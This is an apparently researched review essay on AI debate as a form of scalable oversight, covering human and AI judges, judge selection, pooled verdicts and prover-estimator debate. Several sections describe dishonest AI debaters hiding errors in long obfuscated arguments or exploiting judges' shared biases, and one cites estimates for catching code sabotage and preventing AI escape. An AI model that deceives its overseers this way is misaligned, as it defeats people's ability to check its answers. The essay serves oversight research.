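Debate did better than consultancy mostly because fewer judges gave up right answers. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 12–20% switched to a wrong one after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27–41% after consultancy. An opponent seems to have given judges a reason to keep a right answer that a lone consultant might have talked them out of. Debate was not consistently better at correcting wrong answers. Among the most confident judges who started with a wrong answer, 33% switched to the right one after a debate and 42% after consultancy, although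 that difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with consultancy has a serious weakness, because the debate judges were a more select group and had more practice. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. If the 17 judges left out had scored 50% in consultancy, and everyone had done equally many sessions, the other 51 must have averaged about 63% to produce the overall 60%. Debate's lead among the same people would then be about 7 points instead of 10.

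The rise from 63% to 70% during the debates compares each judge's answers before and after, so this problem does not affect it. But the 7-point gain comes from judges picked for careful engagement, who may use a debate better than most people would.

These human judges assessed only COVID-19 claims. The abstract of the conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human results on climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4–10% across both topics. It does not compare sceptical and mainstream judges on climate claims.

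### Judges who started from a mistaken idea

Carro and colleagues tested judges on subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analyzed the answers of 507. Both debaters were copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each side made three short statements, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up. They also tested AI models as judges, with less encouraging results.

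The judges first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They were grouped by whether this background belief was correct. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

In one debate, a debater defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, pointing out that the ban kept Concorde, a supersonic airliner already in service, off profitable American routes. The opponent replied that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, so there was nothing to ban. That reply is logical if its premise is true, so a judge who doesn't know about Concorde has to decide which debater to believe.

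Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who took part in consultancy, accuracy went from 51% to 49% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, so judges can become more confident without becoming more accurate. The comparison between the two groups is weak because the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final lead was 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24.

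Two further groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Adding them to the 92 gives a better estimate. Of these 324 judges, 48% were right beforehand and 59% afterwards. The published percentages also allow a count of who changed their minds:

| Background belief | Right before | Right after | Started wrong and were corrected | Started right and were misled |
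|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (181 judges) | 65% | 70% | 38% (24 of 64) | 12% (14 of 117) |
| Mistaken (143 judges) | 28% | 44% | 33% (34 of 103) | 28% (11 of 40) |

Debate corrected wrong answers at about the same rate in people with a mistaken background belief as in the others. Accuracy rose more in the mistaken group, by 16 points compared with 6, because so many of its members started with wrong answers. The group's accuracy before the debate was 28%, so even random guessing afterwards would have raised it towards 50%.

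The difference is clearer among people who had started with the right answer. Debate misled 28% of those with a mistaken background belief and 12% of those with a correct one. Subtracting these figures from the correction rates gives a truth advantage of about 5 points in the mistaken group and 26 in the other. The 5 points could easily be chance, and judges with a mistaken background belief may have switched to a wrong answer almost as readily as to the right one.

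As in Wood, Kallgren and Preisler's experiment, a better background seems to have mainly helped people resist bad arguments. For example, a judge who knows that Concorde flew has a reason to reject the claim that nobody could build such an aircraft.

The evidence is still tentative. The 95% interval for the 20-point gap in truth advantage runs from about −1 to 41, and only 40 people in the mistaken group started with the right answer. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. A correct answer to one general question is only a rough sign of knowledge, since anyone could guess it.

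Some of the judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the first question, but 58% was not reliably better than guessing. So the experiment does not show that judges learn something from a debate that they can use on related questions.

### Who the judges were

These experiments provide little evidence about judges with less education. None of them tested judges' reasoning ability or reported whether better-educated judges were more accurate. Rahman's team recorded the human judges' education and used it to describe AI judges modelled on them, but did not publish the human judges' accuracy by education. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), judges of debates about detective stories also stated their highest level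 of education. The published analysis of expertise instead covers their self-reported experience and familiarity with such tasks, neither of which predicted accuracy.

The judges had usually passed through several filters:

| Debates about | Judges | Pay | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (2024) | 5 people who could not program | not stated | all had judged debates for Khan's team |
| COVID-19 (2025) | 51 adults in the United States | about $16 an hour for the entry survey | chosen in stages from 650 people surveyed |
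| Science and technology (2026) | 507 native English speakers | about £10 to £20 an hour | 95% approval rate on Prolific; about 690 recruited |
| Detective stories (2026) | 369 fluent English speakers | $18 an hour, plus $0.50 for a right verdict | 100% approval rate on Prolific; 400 recruited |

Researchers have good reasons for these filters. Answers from people who click through a debate without reading it don't show whether debate works for attentive judges. AI companies could also select their judges, so the accuracy of a selected group may be the relevant figure for them, though it is a poor estimate of the general public's accuracy.

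How researchers select judges can greatly affect the accuracy they publish. Suppose a third of the public would judge debates with 90% accuracy, a third with 70% and a third with 50%. A random sample would average 70%. With the same debates, a researcher who kept only the top two thirds would report 80%, and one who kept only the top third would report 90%.

Selecting judges can also raise or lower debate's measured lead over consultancy. If the same three groups would score 70%, 60% and 50% in consultancy, debate would lead by 10 points in the random sample and by 20 in the top third. But if the top third scored 88% in consultancy, debate would lead by only 2 points among them. In the code pilots, judges did so well in consultancy that debate had little room to help.

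Judges also differ in motivation. Liu's team paid for correct verdicts, which gives people more reason to work through a tedious argument than a flat hourly rate does. According to the elaboration likelihood model, this incentive should matter most for people who dislike hard thinking. In an experiment without an accuracy bonus, a gap between graduates and non-graduates could therefore partly reflect differences in effort.

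Comparing scores across experiments can't fill the gap in the evidence. Khan's judges scored 88% and Carro's 58%, but the difference isn't evidence that Khan's judges were more able, because the two groups answered different questions about different material and judged different debaters.

Measuring the effect of education directly would take many more judges. If graduates reached 75% accuracy after a debate and non-graduates 65%, detecting the difference with one debate per person would take about 650 people. Testing whether debate raises accuracy over consultancy by 10 points more for graduates than for non-graduates would take about 2,800 people, because each group would have to be split between the two procedures.

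Even then, graduates might do better for reasons other than their education. Randomly assigning a short course would avoid this problem. Half of a group of non-programmers could spend a few hours learning to read code, while the other half spent the same time on something unrelated. Both halves would then judge the same debates and consultancies about programs. If the course improved verdicts in debates where everyone could already see the evidence, it probably did so by helping judges follow the arguments. If a test showed that people had learned to read simple programs, but their verdicts were no better than the other half's, that would lend some support to the idea that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

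## Whether weaker AI models can stand in for less able human judges

In many debate experiments, a strong AI model argues both sides and a weaker one picks the winner. The researchers treat the weaker model as a substitute for a person who knows or understands less than the debaters. Using a model is much cheaper than recruiting people, so researchers can collect far more verdicts. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Researchers can also set the judge's ability by choosing a smaller or older model, whereas they cannot change a person's intelligence or schooling.

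The design assumes that weak and strong models differ in roughly the same way as less and more able people. There are reasons to doubt this. Small models tend to be worse than large ones at nearly everything, including reasoning, recalling facts and following instructions, whereas people are often good at some of these and poor at others. Luria's illiterate villagers, for example, reasoned well about things they knew first-hand. By contrast, even a small model has been trained on far more text about science than most graduates will ever read.

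### Judges that gain nothing from a debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study that used AI models as debate judges. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All these models are now long out of date.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of question. But consultancy is a lenient baseline, so a more demanding comparison is with the judge answering alone. When the answer lay in an article that only the debaters could read, debate beat answering alone for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better. (All the judges did best when they simply read the article themselves.) On text questions that hid nothing from the judge, in subjects such as maths, science and logic, the results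 were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | lower |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro could gain little from debates between copies of itself. The two judges in between, which were about equally able, gained a little or nothing.

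The evidence that debate fails when the judge is too weak comes from a single small model, whose failure may have little to do with general ability. It is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail with the least able people. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to AI models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. Asking the AI judges to reason step by step made no difference or made them less accurate. People with little schooling, by contrast, have had a lifetime of practice at listening to both sides of a quarrel.

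### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe the effect of the judge's ability with a curve. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In their debate experiments, the judge plays against the debaters and wins by reaching the right verdict:

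chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((debaters' rating − judge's rating) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the judge is 100 points ahead, it is 64%.

These ratings measure skill at debate only. To relate them to general ability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model cannot play the game at all, so its rating stays at a floor. Above a higher level g₂, extra ability brings no further benefit. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

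rating in the game = floor + slope × (general ability − g₁)

In the debates, the judge's rating rose with general ability on three of the four question sets, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. That makes sense if both debaters are the same model, because extra skill then helps both the true and the false side. On these curves, accuracy falls with a weaker judge but hardly changes when both debaters are stronger.

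Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the supervised system was 400 points more able than the supervisor. The supervisor could use a chain of increasingly able models, each checking the next, wherever this improved the odds. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game in which players must spot a hidden killer), 10.0% for finding sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% for stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation. Success generally fell as the gap in ability grew, and for debate it levelled off near 50%.

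Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than those of the other games only because a coin toss gives the right verdict in half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate was therefore of almost no use to a judge so much weaker than the debaters.

The estimate is also rough, because each set had only 20 questions and the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The curve also cannot predict how well people would judge. People vote in Chatbot Arena but do not compete in it, so the average graduate or non-graduate has no rating.

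### When one objection is enough

In these experiments, researchers often assigned the debaters the answers that the weak judges had to choose between. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a more natural arrangement. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right and argues for that view. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic.

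The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that accepting everything earns little. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own:

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
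| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant, though the larger Qwen pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

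*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program would accept a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. With a critic, it worked out the minimum itself, tried the critic's counterexample and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied, wrongly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it.

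Where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange 94–99% of the time. In the larger Qwen pair, replacing the critic with a second model that solved the problem independently and defended its answer did not produce the same benefit, so the benefit did not come simply from giving judges more to read.

Whether one message would be enough for people probably depends on the subject. A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, whatever the other side replies. In the debate about supersonic flight, a judge who had never heard of Concorde needed one side to answer the other's false claim. Face-to-face discussion also worked better than a single printed argument in the reasoning experiments by Trouche and colleagues.

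The finding about checking is more likely to hold for people, because an untested objection is just another opinion. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, and the pairs that benefited were the most capable. Claude Opus 4.5 is "weak" only compared with Opus 4.6, so its success is little evidence of how people who would struggle to read the problem would do.

### People and models judging the same debates

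Carro and colleagues compared people and AI models directly, using debates on ten scientific and technological topics with ten questions on each.

The 92 people who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, but the starting figure is strangely low, below the 50% expected from guessing. The false statements may have sounded more plausible than the true ones, or the group may have been unlucky, as 92 people guessing at random would get 38 or fewer right about 6% of the time. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

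The low starting accuracy explains only part of the gain, though. Debate changed the minds of 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer (19 of 54), but only 11% of those who began with the right one (4 of 38). At those rates, a group that started at 50% would have reached about 62%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The pattern was similar in the combined group of 324 judges, where debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and overturned 16% of right ones. Their final accuracy of 59% was clearly better than guessing.

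People who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 to 5 points more than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant at any cutoff the researchers used to separate low from high confidence (p > 0.15 each time). A real difference would be welcome because, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a single AI adviser was about as persuasive with false answers as with true ones when people were unsure.

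The models' results look very different:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

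Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The models were weaker than the debaters, but each started out far more accurate than the people did. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so debate could give them little new information, though it could still lead them to abandon correct answers.

The three small models at the bottom of the table also tended to pick whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side opened the debate and 42% when the false side did, and Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the team tested it with beliefs supplied in its instructions. Much of the small models' decline therefore seems to come from a bias that has no obvious connection to knowledge or education.

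To make the models more like uninformed people, the researchers instructed them to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about the general topic. Averaged over both, the models then started near 50%, and two of the five larger ones improved significantly: GPT-4o from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too sweeping. But judges with a mistaken belief responded in very different ways:

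| Judge with a mistaken general belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 improved most clearly when it used its own knowledge and got much worse when it had to play someone who was mistaken. The instructions may explain this, since they told the models to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A person who wrongly thinks that supersonic airliners never flew is not playing a role. Giving models a personal background does not make them reliable substitutes for people either. Carro and colleagues note that in the COVID-19 study by Rahman's team, AI judges with invented identities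 were more accurate than the human judges.

Human and model judges also differed in their confidence. People became more confident after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident. People who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same analysis, but models with a mistaken belief were usually more confident when they were wrong. Trusting only confident verdicts would therefore improve accuracy with these human judges but could reduce it with those models.

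### Which findings apply to people

The safest finding to apply to people is that debate helps a judge who has not seen a text that the debaters can quote, because experiments with human judges found the same thing. It is a reasonable hypothesis that checking objections is important for people too, and it fits the evidence that children and adults accept sound arguments more readily when they can check the steps. The numbers should not be applied to people, because neither the curve fitted by Engels and colleagues nor Gemma 7B's failure shows how able a person must be to judge a debate. Nobody has tested whether one message from a critic is enough for human judges.

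A model can be as accurate as human judges and still be a poor substitute for them if it makes different mistakes. Suppose people and a model each judge 60 out of 100 debates correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right about 36 times, both be wrong about 16 times, and disagree about 48 times. Debaters trained to persuade the model could then learn tricks that fail with people, or never learn to avoid arguments that mislead people.

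Researchers could test this by comparing people's and models' mistakes question by question, on debates that both have judged. Carro and colleagues' published data would allow only a crude first attempt, because their 324 human judges provide about three verdicts for each of the 100 questions.

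## How judges might be chosen, combined and given easier questions

A company that trains AI systems on people's verdicts can deal with differences between judges by choosing and training better judges, pooling the verdicts of many judges, or changing the debate so that each judge has less to work out. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell raised all three as questions for experiments in their 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They asked how well untrained people judge, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether skill on one subject carries over to others, and whether training improves it. They also asked which questions people answer best, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and whether teams beat individuals. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since drawn on these questions for its own list of open research problems.

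### Choosing and training judges

Irving and Askell have an intuition that debate works only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. A judge above it would correct a bias when a debater points it out, so debaters would gain by exposing biases. A weaker judge would prefer arguments that suit their biases, so debaters would learn to supply those. Irving and Askell add that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

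Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train good judges, or "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock did with forecasters. Tetlock found that some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Part of their skill lay in methods that other people could learn, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy one to two years later.

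Finding good judges would take repeated testing, because luck has a large effect on short tests. Suppose 10% of candidates judge debates with 80% accuracy and the rest with 60%, and a company hires everyone who gets at least 16 out of 20 test debates right. About 63% of the good judges and 5% of the others pass, but because the others outnumber the good judges nine to one, only 58% of the people hired are good judges. A second test with the same pass mark would raise that share to 94%, but only about 4% of the original candidates would pass both.

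That may still provide enough people. Irving and Askell thought training an advanced system could take tens of millions of short judgements. Ten million judgements of 15 minutes each would take 1,250 people a year of full-time work. To find that many good judges with the two tests, the company would have to start with about 30,000 candidates, and the testing would take about 7% as long as the judging. In a 2018 talk, Askell said she would rather collect judgements from a vetted and trained pool than from the internet, since more data from badly biased judges might not help.

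A high score on test questions with known answers is useful only if the skill carries over to the questions debate is meant for, and that is harder to know. Irving and Askell think it might, because weighing arguments is a different skill from knowing a subject. They cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

Selecting judges for what they know looks less promising. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports a reanalysis of earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. The results were probably good partly because the human judges knew things the AI models did not. That advantage will shrink as the models improve.

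The best evidence for selecting judges would come from having the same people judge debates on several unrelated subjects. If those who did best on one subject also did best on the others, a company could test judges on questions with known answers and have some confidence in their judgments on other subjects. The evidence so far is indirect. Ability only modestly predicted how well Stanovich and West's students rated arguments, so a company that selected judges by test scores or degrees would turn away many people who are good at judging arguments.

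Researchers have tested the training of judges even less. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with human debaters, wants studies in which well-informed and well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she argues that such studies should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably. Most experiments test only whether debate beats some other method by a statistically significant margin. Showing this requires many judgements, which pushes researchers towards short, cheap debates.

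Judges chosen for their education may also share blind spots and values. Irving and Askell warn that any filter needs careful scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges. One filter they mention compares each judge's verdicts with those of other judges, which could remove the people who notice an error that everyone else makes.

This matters most on moral and political questions. Suppose the question is whether a city should close a polluting factory that employs many people without degrees. A panel of graduates might correctly judge the effects on health and still give the lost jobs less weight than the workers would. Nobody could use an answer key to show that this was a mistake, and whoever chose the test questions would be deciding whose values count. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to remain however much people reflect. When an answer depends on such a disagreement,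 they would have the AI system choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or leave the matter for people to discuss further.

### Combining verdicts

Pooling verdicts is attractive because it can produce good decisions from mediocre judges. Suppose each judge is right with probability p, whatever the other judges decide. The chance that exactly k out of 15 are right is

C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k)

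where C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges from 15. The majority is right if at least eight judges are, so the panel's accuracy is the sum of this expression from k = 8 to k = 15. The table also gives results for a panel of 101:

| Accuracy of each judge | Panel of 15 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 79% | 98% |
| 45% on every question | 35% | 16% |
| 80% on two thirds of questions, 20% on the rest | 67% | 67% |

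The first two rows illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem. Voting makes verdicts more accurate when each judge is right more often than not, and less accurate when each judge is usually wrong.

The judges in the last row are also right 60% of the time on average, so a researcher who knew only the average could not tell them from the judges in the first row. But they show systematic judge error, meaning that most of them make the same mistake on the same kind of question. A panel of them almost always gets the easier two thirds of the questions right and the other third wrong, so extra judges don't help.

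Voting can also turn a moderate difference between groups of judges into a large one. After the debates run by Carro and colleagues, 70% of judges with a correct background belief were right, compared with 44% of those with a mistaken one. If their errors were independent and all the questions equally hard, a majority vote of 15 judges would be right 95% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second.

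Training makes systematic judge error more likely to matter, because a debater rewarded for winning will look for the questions and arguments that mislead most judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the table's last row, if a debater learned to raise the share of misleading questions from a third to a half, the panel's accuracy would fall to 50%, however many judges were on the panel.

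One remedy is to choose judges who make different mistakes. If fifteen graduates are each right 75% of the time but always agree, their majority vote is also right 75% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen people who are each right only 60% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated, is right 79% of the time. A company that picked only the best individual judges could therefore end up with a worse panel.

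Whether people with different schooling make different mistakes depends on which view of persuasion is right. If Coppock is right that most audiences respond alike, a clever false argument would mislead graduates and non-graduates equally, and a panel that mixed them would gain little.

If the errors come from party loyalty, a mixed panel would mainly improve fairness. Suppose judges are right 65% of the time when the truth suits their party and 55% when it doesn't, which is close to the bias Stagnaro and colleagues measured. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 judges from one party would be right 89% of the time when the truth suited that party and 65% when it didn't. An evenly mixed panel would be right about 79% of the time in both cases. Its overall accuracy would be only slightly higher, but its errors would not favour either party.

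Judges could also discuss a case before deciding. In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 22% of Swiss students solved the Linda puzzle alone, and 63% were right after discussing it in small groups. A majority vote among 15 students working alone would be right less than 1% of the time. A vote counts a well-reasoned answer the same as a guess, whereas in a discussion one person can explain a proof to the rest. But groups in a study by Massolo and colleagues did worse than individuals at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and a debater could exploit that kind of error.

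Researchers need many verdicts on each question to find out whether pooling them would work. Larger and more varied panels should help if the majority is wrong on only a few questions and those questions differ between groups of judges. If every group fails on the same questions, the debate itself has to change.

### Allowing for errors that judges share

Irving proposed such a change in 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, although nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim and the other challenges it. The challenger may also choose a rule that covers at most a fraction ε of questions, and replace the judge's answer to any of them with its own.

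For instance, Jones and colleagues' AI advisers more easily persuaded people that 0.999… does not equal 1 than that it does. If a defender built a false conclusion on that mistake, the challenger could overrule the judge on all questions about repeating decimals. But a challenger can also overrule correct answers, so a true conclusion needs support from enough different kinds of question that no permitted rule covers them all. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender would win exactly when its argument survives any set of errors of the permitted size.

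No debater could write out such a rule in full, so the post suggests freezing a copy of the challenger and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the judge. Its answers on a sample of questions would show whether it overrules the judge too often.

The hardest problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often judges are wrong. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, yet trained debaters could steer half of all debates into that 1%. Counting only the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but people may be wrong about far more than 1% of those. One reader of the post objected that the questions bearing on a claim may be a tiny share of all possible questions, in which case a challenger who picked the rule after hearing the claim could overrule the answers to all of them.

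It is also unclear how anyone could estimate ε without knowing the right answers. A reply under the post suggests having larger, more expert teams spend longer on some of the questions. It also suggests raising ε until the debates stop producing useful results, then lowering it slightly. This second method would give a workable setting but wouldn't guarantee that judges' errors are as rare as the setting assumes.

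### Smaller questions and hidden errors

A judge who cannot assess a whole argument may still be able to assess one step of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a long piece of software for a company. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by citing the manual for a library, a package of ready-made code that the function uses. The second replies that the manual describes a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up which version the company uses, and many people who cannot program could do that.

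Even a small question has to be clear to the judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson sided with the lying expert because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert had no way of knowing this and so never corrected it. In a later debate on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask for explanations, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning may be misunderstandings that a judge's questions would clear up.

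Narrowing a debate down to one step works only if the honest debater knows which step is wrong. In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and her colleagues found that a dishonest debater can keep the honest one from knowing this by hiding an error somewhere in a chain of reasoning too long to check. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument.

A dishonest debater could argue that 8,051 has no factors apart from 1 and itself by making three statements: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. These ranges are enough because if 8,051 has any other factors, at least one must be below 90. The third statement is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and anyone with a calculator can find this error. But if the number has hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it has other factors without revealing them, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Both debaters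 then know that one of the statements is false without knowing which.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and a judge who checks a few steps can rarely tell which debater is right. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds it 2% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in the mathematical proof in the original debate proposal, because the proof assumes perfect players, who always know where the error is.

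Prover-estimator debate tries to stop a debater from profiting by hiding an error:

1. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. A second system, the estimator, says how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that smaller claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement settles a single simple claim.

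The prover earns points when an estimate is wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points when the estimate is wrong in the other direction. The size of the error sets the number of points, and later rounds count for more.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers four smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true and labels the main claim false. If the prover picks one smaller claim and challenges its estimate as too low, it gains 0.25 points if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 points if it is false. Its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Challenging the estimate as too high also gains nothing on average. The estimator can therefore avoid defeat by reporting its uncertainty honestly, without finding the false claim.

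An estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument by casting a little doubt on every step, so the procedure accepts only arguments that withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

They illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If eight of 12 studies are favourable, at least two of those eight would have to be wrong before the favourable studies lost their majority. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 20%, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps, a single error would invalidate the proof. If each step has the same 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails could be as high as 60%, so ρ is 12.

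Stability affects how strongly training rewards honesty. In a debate with d rounds after the opening one, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With d = 5, that minimum is about 1/4,000 for the drug argument and 1/3,000,000 for the proof. The debate can also consider only a few smaller claims at once, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of those claims. This factor is about 4,000 for four claims and a billion for ten.

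The guarantee for honest provers also requires them to know the right answer to every smaller claim. The estimator needs knowledge and computing power similar to the prover's, and Irving accepts that a stronger prover could hide errors from it. The definition of stability in an early preprint led to a mistake in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but thinks it does not solve her original examples. She wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from long dishonest ones. The procedure rejects both unless the honest side can find a more stable argument, so it is cautious but may leave many true answers unproven. People's shared errors also remain a problem. When a reader asked what would happen if judges always found positive-sounding claims more probable, Irving replied that such systematic bias could break the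 procedure.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train AI systems with this procedure, using small models and questions about long texts. A stronger AI model replaced the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation, since their models were weak, their debates were short and they never tested hidden errors. The result does show that designing a procedure to reward honesty is not enough if the systems cannot learn from the reward.

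There is evidence that people with little schooling reason well about things they can check, which gives some support to asking judges about single steps of a debate. But a small question can still depend on facts a judge doesn't know, such as whether Concorde ever flew. Researchers could test the approach by giving some people a whole debate and others only its final disputed claim. If the gap between graduates and non-graduates is much smaller for the single claim, smaller questions make education less important. If the gap stays the same, the judges probably lack knowledge that narrowing the question does not supply.

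### Letting the AI systems settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask even less of the judge. Two AI systems that have given different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, which the researchers call the crux. After each exchange, either system can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads it and decides.

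The experiment used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two systems had started with the right answer. Small AI models were the judges. Average accuracy was:

| Procedure | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both systems (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better system's first answer | 64.6% |

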